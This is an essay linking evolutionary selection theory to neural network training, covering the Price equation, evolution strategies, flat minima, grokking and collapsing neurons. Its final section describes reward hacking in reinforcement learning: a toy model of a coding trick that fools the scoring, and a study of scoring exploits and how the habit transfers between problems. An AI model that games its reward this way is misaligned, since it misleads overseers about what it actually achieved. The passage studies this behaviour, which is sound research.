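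Thomas, Hamant and colleagues (2026), in *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution*, defend a more modest version. They use selection for function to describe systems such as tumours and mats of bacteria, where new arrangements keep forming and some last longer than others, but do not offer it as a rival to Darwinian explanations. They also say it needs several arrangements side by side, which rules out a single biosphere.

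### What accumulation requires

Okasha wrote in 2006 that selection among things that don't reproduce is not very interesting and will not lead to adaptations. Atoms differ in how likely they are to decay, and buildings in how likely they are to be demolished, but neither becomes better designed as a result. Godfrey-Smith added in 2009 that without reproduction, members of a population can differ in fitness only if the population shrinks.

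The example with 1,000 entities partly supports them. The survivors acquire something new, but by step 50 only 55 entities have the first change. If each of these had a 1 per cent chance per step of acquiring a second change, that would happen about once every two steps, and less often as more of them die. If the entities could copy themselves and keep their numbers at 1,000, nearly all would eventually have the first change, and about ten per step would acquire the second. Sexual organisms can also combine useful mutations that arose in different individuals, whereas entities that don't reproduce can't pass their changes to each other.

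Arthur nevertheless argues that complex adaptations can accumulate without a population or reproduction. He adapts Dawkins's example of a lock with 23 wheels, each with 26 letters, that opens only for one phrase. Someone who spins all the wheels once a second would need about 10²⁵ years on average to find it. If every correct letter stays in place while the other wheels keep spinning, the average wait is less than two minutes. Even if the letters have to be found in a fixed order, the average wait is only about ten minutes. Keeping partial successes makes the search fast, and this requires only one lock.

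A large population doesn't make up for failing to keep partial successes. A trillion planets with one random try each would be expected to match only about eight of the 23 letters. Arthur concludes that luck among many planets is a poor explanation for something as complex as planetary regulation. That conclusion depends on how complex the regulation is, since Daisyworld needs only two kinds of daisy to regulate itself.

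Arthur gives three conditions for cumulative selection. An entity's features must vary at random, some of its states must last longer than others, and the variation must be slow enough that the entity can build on its gains before losing them. Lewontin's three conditions are a special case in which the entity is a population. A set of objects that merely wear out at different rates does not meet Arthur's conditions because no new variation arises.

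Pando, a grove of aspen trunks that share one root system, meets the conditions for selection. New trunks come up at varying distances from old ones, and trunks live longer in good soil. Each new trunk also grows within about 40 metres of its parent, in a grove that covers about 40 hectares, so trunks can gradually fill a good patch. If new trunks could appear anywhere in the grove, the trunks already in a good patch would give it no lasting advantage.

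The lock makes accumulation look easier than it would be for a planet, because a wrong letter only wastes time, while a bad change to the climate could kill everything. Arthur's conditions assume that the entity does not die out, though he acknowledges that the possibility of extinction sometimes matters.

Arthur and Wilkinson think it doesn't matter whether biologists agree to call any of this Darwinian, because the name doesn't affect whether persistence explains a feature of the Earth. But reproduction is hard to leave out of the explanation. Pando can do without offspring because its trunks produce new trunks, and Daisyworld can because its daisies produce new daisies. Of Arthur's main examples, only a neural network in training changes without any copying of its parts.

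## How far does the mathematics of selection describe the training of neural networks?

In one case, selection and learning follow the same arithmetic. Suppose a factory makes two kinds of lamp that look alike. One flashes green 90 per cent of the time and the other 80 per cent. Someone buys a lamp, thinks both kinds equally likely, and sees 20 green flashes in a row. By Bayes's rule, the standard method for revising probabilities given new evidence, there is now about a 91 per cent chance that the lamp is the first kind and a 9 per cent chance that it is the second. These figures match the shares of sturdy and fragile objects left after 20 periods in the earlier example, because each flash multiplies the two probabilities by 0.9 and 0.8, just as each period multiplied the numbers of objects.

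### Hypotheses as a population

Biologists describe how selection changes the shares of different types with the replicator equation:

new share = old share × fitness / average fitness

Bayes's rule has the same form:

new probability = old probability × likelihood / average likelihood

The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true. After the first green flash, the probability of the first kind of lamp is 0.5 × 0.9/0.85, or about 53 per cent. Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, credits Harper and Shalizi with noticing the match independently in 2009. The arithmetic is simplest with the logarithm of the odds, which *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) treats as the natural scale for selection. Every green flash adds the same amount to the log odds, about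 0.118.

The match between Bayes's rule and the replicator equation is exact but narrow. An animal's fitness can depend on how common other types are, as when a mild animal does better among other mild ones, but the likelihood of a hypothesis doesn't depend on how probable its rivals are. For this reason, Harper's *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) treats Bayes's rule as a special case of the replicator equation. Neither formula can produce anything new, because a type or hypothesis that starts at zero stays there. Shalizi's *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) therefore compares updating to natural selection without variation. Iacovacci adds that the match fails when the equation includes mutation, and that it doesn't account for chance.

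*Universal Darwinism as a process of Bayesian inference* (Campbell, 2016) concluded that natural selection is a process of inference. *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change* (Frank, 2012) disagreed, saying that the analogy between selection and Bayesian inference offered "little more than a match of labels". Frank's judgement seems closer to the truth, because the same formula also describes processes that nobody considers learning, such as savings accounts with different interest rates changing their shares of a family's wealth.

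### From a population to a point

Frank (2025) takes the comparison much further in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, deriving one formula for natural selection and most methods of training neural networks. He starts from the Price equation, which has a selection term, Cov(*w*, *z*), and a transmission term, E(*w*Δ*z*). In a neural network, parameters take the place of traits.

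He begins by rewriting the covariance. If *f* is the slope of the straight line that best fits fitness against the trait, then

Cov(*w*, *z*) = Var(*z*) × *f*

Suppose the speeds of deer, in kilometres per hour, have a variance of 4, and each extra kilometre per hour raises a deer's relative fitness by 0.05. Selection then raises the average speed by 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 kilometres per hour in one generation. If the variance were half as large, the increase would be too. For several traits, *f* becomes a list of slopes, and the variance becomes a table, *M*, which also records how the traits vary together. If fast deer tend to have long legs, selection for speed lengthens legs too.

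Frank then lets the population narrow until its members are almost identical. Suppose performance is the cube of the trait, and there are two variants, with trait values of 1 and 3. The line through them has a slope of (27 − 1)/2 = 13. Variants at 1.9 and 2.1 give a slope of 12.01, and as the two values approach 2, the slope approaches 12, which is the slope of the curve at that point. The gradient is the list of these slopes, one for each parameter. Gradient descent uses the same quantity with the sign reversed, because it lowers a loss instead of raising fitness.

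As the population narrows, its variance shrinks towards zero, and the selection term shrinks with it. Frank then replaces the variance with something else, such as the step size that a programmer chooses for a training algorithm. He justifies this by noting that the selection term depends only on *M* and *f*, so two populations with the same values shift by the same amount, whatever mixture of variants they contain. He therefore thinks the formula can describe a single moving point just as well.

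### One formula for many algorithms

The complete law is

change = *Mf* + *b* + *ξ*

Frank calls *f* the force and *M* the metric, because *M* sets how far a given force moves the parameters in each direction. The bias, *b*, comes from the transmission term and covers changes that the force doesn't cause directly. The last term, *ξ*, is noise that averages to zero.

| Process | Metric | Force | Bias | Noise |
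|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | How traits vary, separately and together | Slope of fitness against each trait | Changes between parent and offspring | Chance |
| Plain gradient descent | A fixed step size | Gradient | None | None, if each step uses all the data |
| Adam | A separate step size for each parameter | Gradient | Momentum from earlier gradients | Random choice of training examples |

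Adam, one of the most widely used training algorithms, divides each parameter's step by the recent size of that parameter's gradient. If one parameter's gradient is always 10 and another's is always 0.1, plain gradient descent moves the first parameter 100 times as far as the second, whereas Adam moves both about equally. Adam also averages over earlier gradients, so parameters tend to keep moving in the same direction.

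Frank himself points out a difference that the table doesn't show. In a population, mutation and past selection determine the metric. If all the deer have legs of the same length, selection can't lengthen them, even if longer legs would help a lot. A programmer can choose the metric, and so can move the parameters in any direction that has a slope.

### Inner and outer loops

Frank also applies the Price equation at two levels, as Price did with groups and their members. Each level then has its own metric, force and bias. He compares this to training methods in which a fast learning loop runs inside a slow one.

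In some of these methods, the outer loop discards what the inner loop has learned. Frank's first example is a model by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan, in which a string of 20 ones and zeros has to match a target. Only about one string in a million does, and a near miss earns nothing, so selection can't favor strings that are closer to the target. If each individual can also try random changes during its life, with every digit flipping with probability 0.1, a string with one wrong digit hits the target about once in 74 tries, one with two wrong digits about once in 670, and one with three about once in 6,000. Strings nearer the target now do better, and selection can improve them step by step, even though offspring inherit the original string and not the changed one.

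Model-agnostic meta-learning applies this idea to a single network. The inner loop trains the network briefly on a task. The outer loop then discards the trained parameters and adjusts the starting parameters so that brief training will work better next time.

The look-ahead optimizer, by contrast, keeps part of what the inner loop learned. After several fast steps, it moves a stored set of parameters part of the way towards the result and restarts from there. Frank likens this kind of outer loop to selection between groups. The comparison is strained because the look-ahead optimizer runs only one inner loop at a time, so there are no groups to select between.

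### Following one lineage

In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) calls Frank's law "taxonomic rather than generative". The law sorts the parts of an algorithm into four categories but doesn't specify what sort of population, if any, would evolve as the algorithm does. Grimmer objects mainly to the noise term, which Frank adds to complete the formula without deriving it from biology.

Grimmer instead imagines a vast asexual population in which each genotype is a list of numbers, like the parameters of a network. He follows the average of one lineage. In every generation, mutation increases the lineage's variance by a fixed amount, μ². To keep the variance manageable, he continues with a randomly chosen part of the lineage and ignores the rest. Because the parts have different averages, this choice shifts the average he follows by a random amount, and the shifts tend to be larger when the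 parts are narrower. This is his version of genetic drift, which is change in a population due to chance.

The average of the lineage therefore moves by its variance times the slope of (the logarithm of) fitness, plus drift. The variance plays the part of the learning rate, as programmers call the step size. If the variance is small, the drift must satisfy

variance of the drift = μ² − (next variance − current variance)

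Suppose mutation adds 0.001 per generation and the lineage's variance is 0.010. Keeping the learning rate at 0.010 requires drift with a variance of 0.001, while lowering it to 0.008 requires 0.003. The learning rate can't rise above 0.011 in one generation, because the variance of the drift can't be negative.

Grimmer proves that with this noise added, gradient descent and several more elaborate methods describe lineages in such a population to a good approximation. Adam does not, because its momentum can carry parameters across regions where fitness is flat, which a lineage can cross only by drift. His main fix stretches the lineage's variance in the direction of past gradients, so that past success strengthens present selection but can't replace it.

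He tested the repaired version on the Rosenbrock function, a standard two-parameter problem whose best solutions lie along a narrow, curving ridge. Plain gradient ascent with noise wandered almost at random because it had to take tiny steps to remain a faithful simulation. Adam and the repaired Adam both solved the problem. This shows that Adam can still work after the repair, but not how well the new version would train a network with billions of parameters.

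Grimmer's result gives the comparison more content than Frank's law does, but ordinary training doesn't quite fit it. Programmers usually lower the learning rate during training, and they don't add the noise that his formula then requires. A normal training run also follows only one lineage, so the rest of the population exists only in the mathematics. Recovering it would require running an enormous number of lineages and weighting each by its accumulated fitness.

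### What the match leaves out

If we apply the Price equation directly to an ordinary training run, without taking Frank's limit, the population is a single network, so all of the change counts as transmission, as it does for a single Earth. The network improves without any rival set of parameters dying out. Levins and Lewontin would call this change transformational, like the ageing of a star.

The changes also arise differently. Iacovacci compares each mutation to an experiment in which the unmutated parent is the control, and the result shows only in how well the offspring does. Gradient descent doesn't need such trials, because backpropagation uses the network's equations to calculate how a slight change in each parameter would affect the loss. Testing one parameter at a time would take a billion trials for a network with a billion parameters.

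Frank writes that his law is "not an empirical hypothesis". Any change in the parameters fits it, because whatever the metric and force don't account for can be counted as bias or noise. A training run that ruined a network would fit as well as one that improved it. We therefore can't infer from gradient descent's having this form whether training will produce what selection has produced in animals, such as altruists and cheats.

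Frank defends the comparison by arguing that competing variants needn't all exist at once. When each training step uses a random sample of the data, the parameters fluctuate, and the values they take over time can stand in for a population spread out in space. Grimmer also defends the comparison. He rejects the common view that evolution works without gradients, and says that fitness gradients are "what selection implicitly and automatically computes". He also describes a 2021 result by Stephen Whitelam and colleagues, who mutated a network's parameters at random and accepted or rejected each mutation with a probability that depended on its effect. With small mutations, this process approximated gradient descent with noise.

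Blind trials and calculated steps can follow much the same path, though they usually require very different amounts of computation. But a single network still has no rivals. Its earlier parameters don't exist alongside its present ones, so the earlier ones can't exploit the present ones or crowd them out. Frank's argument about *M* and *f* also covers only one step at a time. The variation that selection leaves for the next generation depends on the mixture of variants, and a single set of parameters has no such mixture.

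### Training with real populations

Some training methods do use populations. In an evolution strategy, the computer makes many copies of a network, adds different random numbers to the parameters of each, and scores them all. It then shifts the original parameters by a weighted average of the random changes, giving more weight to changes that scored well. Like mutations, these changes are made without regard to whether they will improve the score, but the copies last only one round. They all contribute to a single new parent, whose copies receive new random changes, so selection never uses up the variation.

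Earlier researchers typically used 10,000 copies or more for networks with at most a few million parameters, and the method seemed unworkable for large language models. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters using only 30 copies per round. Their main task, Countdown, is to reach a target number by arithmetic, for example 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. One model with 3 billion parameters improved from 10.0 to 60.5 per cent correct, while the best reinforcement learning method they tried reached 32.5 per cent. Across seven models, the average gain was 36.4 percentage points, compared with 21.4 for the best reinforcement learning method.

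Qiu and colleagues also rewarded a model for giving short answers. When trained with reinforcement learning, the model sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols, which did not happen with the evolution strategy. They suggest that this is because an evolution strategy favours parameters whose near neighbours also score well, and a trick that exploits the scoring tends to stop working after a small change to the parameters. Grimmer mentions a similar effect in populations of evolving computer programs, called "survival of the flattest". At high mutation rates, selection favours programs that tolerate mutations over those with the highest fitness.

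Later comparisons were less one-sided. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on four tasks, once with an evolution strategy and once with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. Accuracy was similar, for example 75.1 and 74.5 per cent on Countdown. But the evolution strategy moved the parameters about 90 times as far, in a direction almost at right angles to GRPO's.

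Hoy and colleagues explain most of this distance as a random walk in directions that make little difference to the task. According to their theory, the square of the distance is about

α²*dT*/*N*

where α is the learning rate, *d* the number of parameters, *T* the number of rounds and *N* the number of copies. With α = 0.00075, 4 billion parameters, 100 rounds and 30 copies, this gives a distance of about 87, and the measured distance after the first task was 87.3. After all four tasks, or 400 rounds, the formula gives 173, and the measured distance was 173.0. Nearly all of the movement was therefore the equivalent of genetic drift, which is also stronger in small populations.

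This drift may weaken abilities the model already had. After training on the four tasks in turn, the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent with the evolution strategy and rose to 78.3 with GRPO. But its score on a test of following instructions rose by 2.2 points with the evolution strategy and fell by 1.3 with GRPO. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) also reports that models trained with an evolution strategy lost earlier skills, and that their parameter changes were about 1,000 times as large as with GRPO.

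Other researchers have reduced the computation the method needs. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduced EGGROLL, which builds the random changes to each table of parameters by multiplying two much thinner tables. For a table with 4,096 rows and columns, this can take as few as 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. According to the formula in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026), this increases the sampling variance at this size by only about 0.1 per cent. Evolution strategies also suit goals that are hard to optimise with gradients. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) used one because its goal depended on the relation between two separate outputs, a model's answer to a question and its answer about its own knowledge.

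Population-based training is closer to natural selection, because competing networks persist from one round to the next. Several networks learn by gradient descent in parallel, and occasionally a copy of a strong network replaces a weak one. Suppose four networks score 60, 70, 80 and 90. If a copy of the best replaces the worst, the average rises from 75 to 82.5. If further training then adds 2 points to every score, the average reaches 84.5. The Price equation applies literally here, with selection contributing 7.5 points and transmission, which includes gradient descent, contributing 2.

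In evolutionary program search, the members of the population are computer programs. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, uses language models to rewrite promising programs, tests the results automatically and keeps the better ones for further rewriting. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. These programs vary, differ in success and pass on most of their text, so they meet Lewontin's three conditions. But their variation isn't blind, because a language model trained on a great deal of working code mostly proposes changes that at least run, while a random edit usually breaks a program.

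## What survives inside a single network as it trains?

Although an ordinary training run has only one network, training may stay near some parameter settings and move away from others, and some parts of the network may grow while others fade. So two kinds of thing might persist. One is a solution, meaning a setting of all the parameters at which training comes to rest. The other is a circuit, a set of weights inside the network that does one job, such as adding two numbers. (Weights are the parameters that set how strongly one unit of the network, or neuron, affects another.)

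### Minima that training can't stay at

A large network can usually fit its training examples perfectly in many different ways. Some of these solutions work much better than others on new examples, so it matters which one the network settles into during training.

Suppose a network has one parameter, at distance *x* from a minimum of the loss. Near the minimum, the loss is roughly ½*ax*², where *a* is the curvature, or how quickly the slope changes. The slope at *x* is *ax*, so a step of size *s* changes the distance from *x* to *x* − *sax*, which multiplies it by (1 − *sa*). The distance shrinks only if this factor is between −1 and 1, which requires *a* to be below 2/*s*.

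With a step size of 0.1, the curvature limit is 20. If the curvature is 5, each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 0.5, so a displacement of 1 shrinks to 0.5 and then 0.25. If the curvature is 25, the factor is −1.5, and the displacement goes from 1 to −1.5 to 2.25 because each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. A network placed exactly at the steeper minimum would stay there, but any disturbance would grow. Training is therefore stable only at the flatter minimum, even if both fit the data equally well.

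When there are many parameters, the direction with the highest curvature determines whether training is stable at a given step size. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with curvatures of 20 and 1. Training converges at a step size of 0.09 but diverges along the steeper direction at 0.11.

Most training is noisy, because each step uses only a random sample of the data. Wu, Ma and E (2018), in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, showed that this makes the condition stricter. Suppose there are two training examples, and at some minimum the loss on one has a curvature of 1 and the loss on the other a curvature of 29. The average is 15, so training on both at once multiplies the distance by −0.5 and stays. But if each step uses one example at random, the factor is either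 0.9 or −1.9. One step of each kind multiplies the distance by −1.71, so training leaves. At a minimum where both curvatures are 15, the factor is always −0.5 and noisy training stays too. With one example per step, the condition is

(1 − *sa*)² + *s*²*v* ≤ 1

where *a* is now the average curvature and *v* is its variance between examples. Here the left side is 0.25 + 0.01 × 196 = 2.21.

Wu and colleagues tested this on images of clothing, some with random labels. They first trained a network on all the images at every step, with a step size of 0.1, until it fitted them. At that solution, their measure of how much the curvature differed between images was 51.7. According to the theory, training could stay there only if this measure was below about 10 with one image per step, 20 with four and 100 with a hundred. As predicted, the network left the solution when they switched to one or four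 images per step. It stayed when they used a hundred.

### The edge of stability

The condition only requires the curvature to be below the limit, so it doesn't explain why full-data training ended so close to that limit. With a step size of 0.1, Wu and colleagues found average curvatures of 19.6 and 19.8 in two image tasks, against a limit of 20. They guessed that steep minima are more common than flat ones.

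Cohen and colleagues found a more direct explanation by following the curvature during training. When each step used all the data, the highest curvature tended to rise until it reached 2/*s*, where *s* is the step size, then hovered there or slightly above. They called this regime the edge of stability. In it, the loss fluctuated from step to step but fell over longer periods. When they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300, which raised the limit from 200 to 300, the curvature immediately began to rise again. They could not explain why the curvature rises.

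Contrary to the simple rule, the swings of a network above the limit stop growing, because real losses are not perfect parabolas. Suppose the slope at *x* is 25*x* − 5*x*³. The curvature at the bottom is 25, but the sides rise less steeply than a parabola's. At *x* = 1 the slope is 20, so with a step size of 0.1 the next step takes the parameter to −1, and the one after takes it back. The swings therefore grow to this size and then stay there. *Rod Flow* (2026) analyses a curve of this form. With many parameters, the swings also push the network towards places with lower curvature. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that Damian and colleagues proved this in 2023.

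These early experiments used small networks, mostly for images. Two 2026 studies looked at language models and partly disagree. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, trained a model with 150 million parameters and concluded that most of the training happens at an edge of stability, whatever the size of the random sample. The average curvature sets the limit when samples are large, and noise sets it when they are smaller. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, studied models with up to 787 million parameters and found training at the edge in most conditions, but not when the samples were very small or when the step size had become small, as it usually does late in training. Meterez and colleagues reply that Cai's group varied only the step size, so they could not tell whether noise or large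 steps caused the instability. If so, the two groups disagree mostly about what counts as an edge.

Cai and colleagues also found that the loss always curved downwards in some directions. If the curvature *a* in one direction is −1, the factor (1 − *sa*) is 1 + *s*, which is above 1 for every step size *s*. So training never settled at a minimum in these language models, and the stability condition describes which regions their training can pass through rather than where it stops.

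### Flat minima and good solutions

Researchers became interested in curvature largely because they hoped it would explain why networks do well on new examples. At a flat minimum, small changes to the parameters barely alter the loss, so the parameters can be specified with fewer digits. This suggests a simpler solution that is less fitted to accidents of the data.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) objected that curvature depends on how one writes the parameters. In many networks, a neuron passes on positive signals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying its incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output the same for every input, but can change the curvature enormously.

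For example, one such neuron has an incoming weight *u* and an outgoing weight *v*, and is trained to turn an input of 1 into an output of 1. Its loss is ½(*uv* − 1)², so every positive pair with *uv* = 1 is a perfect solution. The highest curvature there is *u*² + *v*², which is 2 for *u* = *v* = 1 and 100.01 for *u* = 10 and *v* = 0.1. With a step size of 0.1, training can stay at the first pair but not the second, although both compute the same function.

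Dinh's objection therefore refutes the simple claim that flatness makes a solution good, but not the stability condition. Gradient descent moves the parameters as the programmer has written them, so the parameterization affects where training can stay. In Sober's terms, there is selection for low curvature, and selection of whatever function comes with it. Sometimes the function doesn't change at all. *Learning the identity* (2026) studies two-layer networks that learn to reproduce their input. Many different pairs of layers can do this, and the paper examines which pairs gradient noise favours when the training answers contain errors.

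Later work has tried to defend the link between flatness and good performance. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) builds on measures of curvature that don't change when someone rewrites the parameters. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) examines how flat rescaling can make a bad solution. But it reports that researchers have constructed flat solutions that fail on new examples, and *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) found that models on artificial tasks could generalise perfectly whether they were sharp or flat. Flatness may go with good solutions in some kinds of network, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. In the clothing experiment with correct labels, training on one image at a time moved the network out of a steep solution but raised accuracy on new images only from 80.0 to 80.7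 per cent.

### Memorising and general circuits

Several circuits can exist in a network at once, so they can compete more directly than solutions do. The clearest evidence comes from a puzzle called grokking. Researchers train a small network on part of an addition table for "clock" arithmetic, in which numbers return to 0 after, say, 112. The network soon gets every training example right but nearly every new one wrong. If training continues long enough, it suddenly becomes accurate on new examples too.

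*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to competition between two circuits. One memorises the training examples, and the other calculates the answer by a general method. Neel Nanda and colleagues had worked out that method, which uses trigonometry, in an earlier study.

The competition depends on weight decay, a common addition to the loss proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Even after a network gets every training example right, it can lower its loss by becoming more confident. This requires larger weights, and weight decay penalises that growth. Suppose that for the same confidence the memorising circuit needs squared weights that sum to 100, and the general circuit needs only 50. Gradient descent can then lower the total loss by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorising one. This takes time because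 the general circuit develops more slowly.

Varma and colleagues tested this reasoning in a simulation with two ready-made circuits of adjustable strength. When the general circuit needed larger weights than the memorising one, accuracy on new examples never improved. When both circuits developed equally fast, accuracy improved immediately.

Each additional example makes memorising more expensive, whereas the general method already covers it. So there should be a critical number of examples, below which memorising is cheaper. The researchers derived several predictions from this:

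- **Cost of memorising.** They trained some networks on random answers, which can only be memorised, and others on so much data that the general circuit dominated. As predicted, the weights needed for a given confidence grew with the number of examples only in the first group, though individual runs varied a lot.
- **"Ungrokking".** A network that has learned the general method should go back to memorising if training continues on few enough of the same examples. Accuracy on new examples did collapse around a critical number. The strength of weight decay made no difference to the final accuracy, as expected, since it changes the cost of both circuits in the same proportion.
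- **"Semi-grokking".** Near the critical number, a mixture of both circuits might survive. At least 6 of 200 runs ended this way, including one with 83 per cent accuracy on new examples. The theory allowed this result but did not require it.

Ungrokking is the most impressive of these results because few people would have expected a network to lose a general method when its training included no new examples. It also resembles selection reversing when an environment changes, since the circuit that prevails with many training examples is displaced when there are few.

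Varma and colleagues admitted that grokking also happens without weight decay, which their theory doesn't explain. They suspected that gradient descent itself has an effect similar to weight decay. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) supports part of their account. In its experiments, a measure of weight size ended between 13.1 and 26.7 in runs that generalised and between 35.6 and 150 in runs that only memorised. But *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking without weight decay in networks whose weights kept growing, so shrinking weights can't be necessary for grokking.

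Weight decay may also do different things before and after the change. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) switched it off once a network had grokked a task with nested brackets, and accuracy fell by only 0.009. The paper concluded that weight decay compresses the circuit but does not produce the generalisation. That goes too far, because removing weight decay afterwards can't show whether it helped the general circuit prevail in the first place. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), a network trained without weight decay generalised but lost the ability much later, while an otherwise identical network with a little weight decay kept it.

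The speed of the two circuits has been harder to use for predictions. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) tested whether grokking begins at the model size where memorising and generalising take equally long. When weight decay varied, only 19 of 42 combinations gave usable measurements, and knowing this model size did not improve predictions based on weight decay and the size of the addition table. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) notes that surveys of the field allow for several mechanisms, depending on the loss and the network. Competition between circuits is probably one of them.

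General circuits also compete with one another. The trigonometric method uses waves of different frequencies, and an untrained network contains weak traces of many of these frequencies. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) found that only a few survive training, and that a frequency is more likely to survive if it starts with a strong signal or a large gradient.

### Neurons that vanish

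Noise can also remove parts of a network. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) describes two states that training can't leave. If all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero, in most modern networks their gradients are zero too, so they stay at zero. If two neurons in the same layer have identical weights, they receive identical updates and remain identical. In both cases the network behaves like a smaller one.

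Gradient noise can draw a network towards these states because the noise shrinks as the network gets closer. Suppose each step multiplies a small weight by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The weight tends to shrink even though the average factor is 1.05, because one step of each kind multiplies it by 0.9. After ten of each, it is about a third of its original size. The same arithmetic explains why a type whose number of offspring varies can lose to a steady type with the same average. In a continuous version with average growth rate μ and noise strength ζ, the weight collapses to zero when μ is below ζ²/2. A neuron can therefore vanish even though keeping it would have lowered the training loss.

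Chen and colleagues looked for this collapse in two standard image-recognition networks and found large clusters of nearly identical neurons. Larger step sizes usually left fewer independent neurons. Networks that trained longer with a large step size also did better on new images after the researchers reduced the step size. The collapse may have caused the improvement, as it provably does in a simplified linear model, but the image experiments show only that the two occurred together.

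Later work has extended the idea, but how far it applies is still unsettled. *Deep Weight Factorization* (2025) proves that a similar trap exists in networks that store each weight as a product of several numbers, and says that researchers still don't understand well when a network collapses or which simpler structure it collapses to. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) reports that the noise of training can't reverse a collapse in linear networks. A lost neuron in such a network is then like an extinct type in a population without mutation.

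### Sorting or selection?

Solutions, circuits and neurons meet Lewontin's three conditions to different degrees:

| | Variation | Differences in success | Heritability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions | Only over time, since a network has one setting at once | Training leaves some and stays near others | No offspring |
| Circuits | Several at once | Some gain strength while others lose it | No offspring, but a circuit largely keeps its structure from step to step |
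| Neurons | Many at once | Some vanish or become duplicates | No offspring, but most weights change little in one step |

The circuits in a network don't reproduce. One could count each circuit as its own successor, as Bourrat does with survivors in the Price equation, but heritability would then mean only that a circuit changes little from one moment to the next.

Toman and Flegr, in *Stability-based sorting* (2017), use the title term for processes of this kind, in which things that last accumulate and the rest disappear, whether or not they have ancestors or descendants. One of their examples is snow cover, where the more durable snowflakes build up. They treat natural selection as a special case in which things also compete to copy themselves. The word "sorting" comes from Vrba and Gould's *The hierarchical expansion of sorting and selection* (1986), which used it for differences in success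 whatever their cause, and kept "selection" for one possible cause.

"Sorting by stability" describes what happens to solutions better than "selection" does. Training moves away from a minimum that is too steep for its step size, but a minimum where it can stay does not spread. The name also fits vanished neurons, because training can bring a neuron to zero but cannot bring it back.

Sorting describes circuits less well, because strong circuits can grow faster than weak ones. In Varma's simulation, each circuit's strength is the product of two numbers, and the larger one number is, the faster training changes the other. This amplifies early success, much as reproduction does. Toman and Flegr say that sorting lacks this amplification and therefore can't normally create complex adaptations.

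Even with amplification, competition explains only why the general circuit replaced the memorising one, not how a network came to contain a trigonometric method for addition. Gradient descent produced that method, and gradient descent doesn't depend on blind trial and error.

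## Does reinforcement learning select motives by the behaviour they cause?

Reinforcement learning brings trial and error back into training. When a language model learns to predict text, the next word is already in the data, so gradient descent can make that word more likely even if the model had assigned it almost no probability. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce an action before it can be scored. The algorithm then strengthens whatever computations produced the actions with above-average scores.

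Psychologists have described animal learning in similar terms. Skinner (1981) argued in *Selection by Consequences* that a causal pattern first recognised in natural selection also shapes individual behaviour and the evolution of cultures. A rat that happens to press a lever and gets food will press it more often, although it could not have foreseen the food the first time. Skinner thought this pattern occurred only in living things, "or in machines made by living things".

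The causes of behaviour are harder to identify in a trained model. Two models can act alike throughout training for different reasons, and then act differently when circumstances change.

### Actions that never occur

Suppose a model can respond to coding tasks in two ways. An honest attempt earns an average reward of 0.8, because the model can solve only 80 per cent of the tasks, and a trick that fools the scoring always earns 1. These rewards come from Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* (2026), a mathematical study by an AI safety research group. Each action has a strength, and stronger actions are more likely. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, each update changes an action's strength in proportion to

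probability of the action × (its reward − average reward)

If the two actions are equally likely, the average reward is 0.9, and the trick's strength rises by 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 times the step size. If the model uses the trick only 1 per cent of the time, the average is 0.802 and the strength rises by 0.01 × 0.198, or about 0.002, times the step size. The trick's advantage over the average is larger, but its strength grows about 25 times more slowly. If the trick's probability is zero, its strength doesn't grow at all, however high the reward would have been.

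The formula averages over everything the model might do, but real training uses a limited number of attempts. If the model uses the trick on average once in 10,000 attempts and training consists of 1,000 attempts, there is about a 90 per cent chance that the trick never appears, in which case the rewards contain no information about it.

In a neural network, different actions share some of their computations, so rewarding one trick can make other tricks more likely. How much this happens seems to depend on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of about 750 coding problems and 26 ways to exploit the scoring. The researchers found it harder than they expected to get reinforcement learning to produce reward hacking, which means earning high scores in unintended ways. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to carry the habit from one problem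 to another. When they instead trained models on examples of hacking, the GPT-OSS family carried the habit over much more readily.

### Reward and the pursuit of reward

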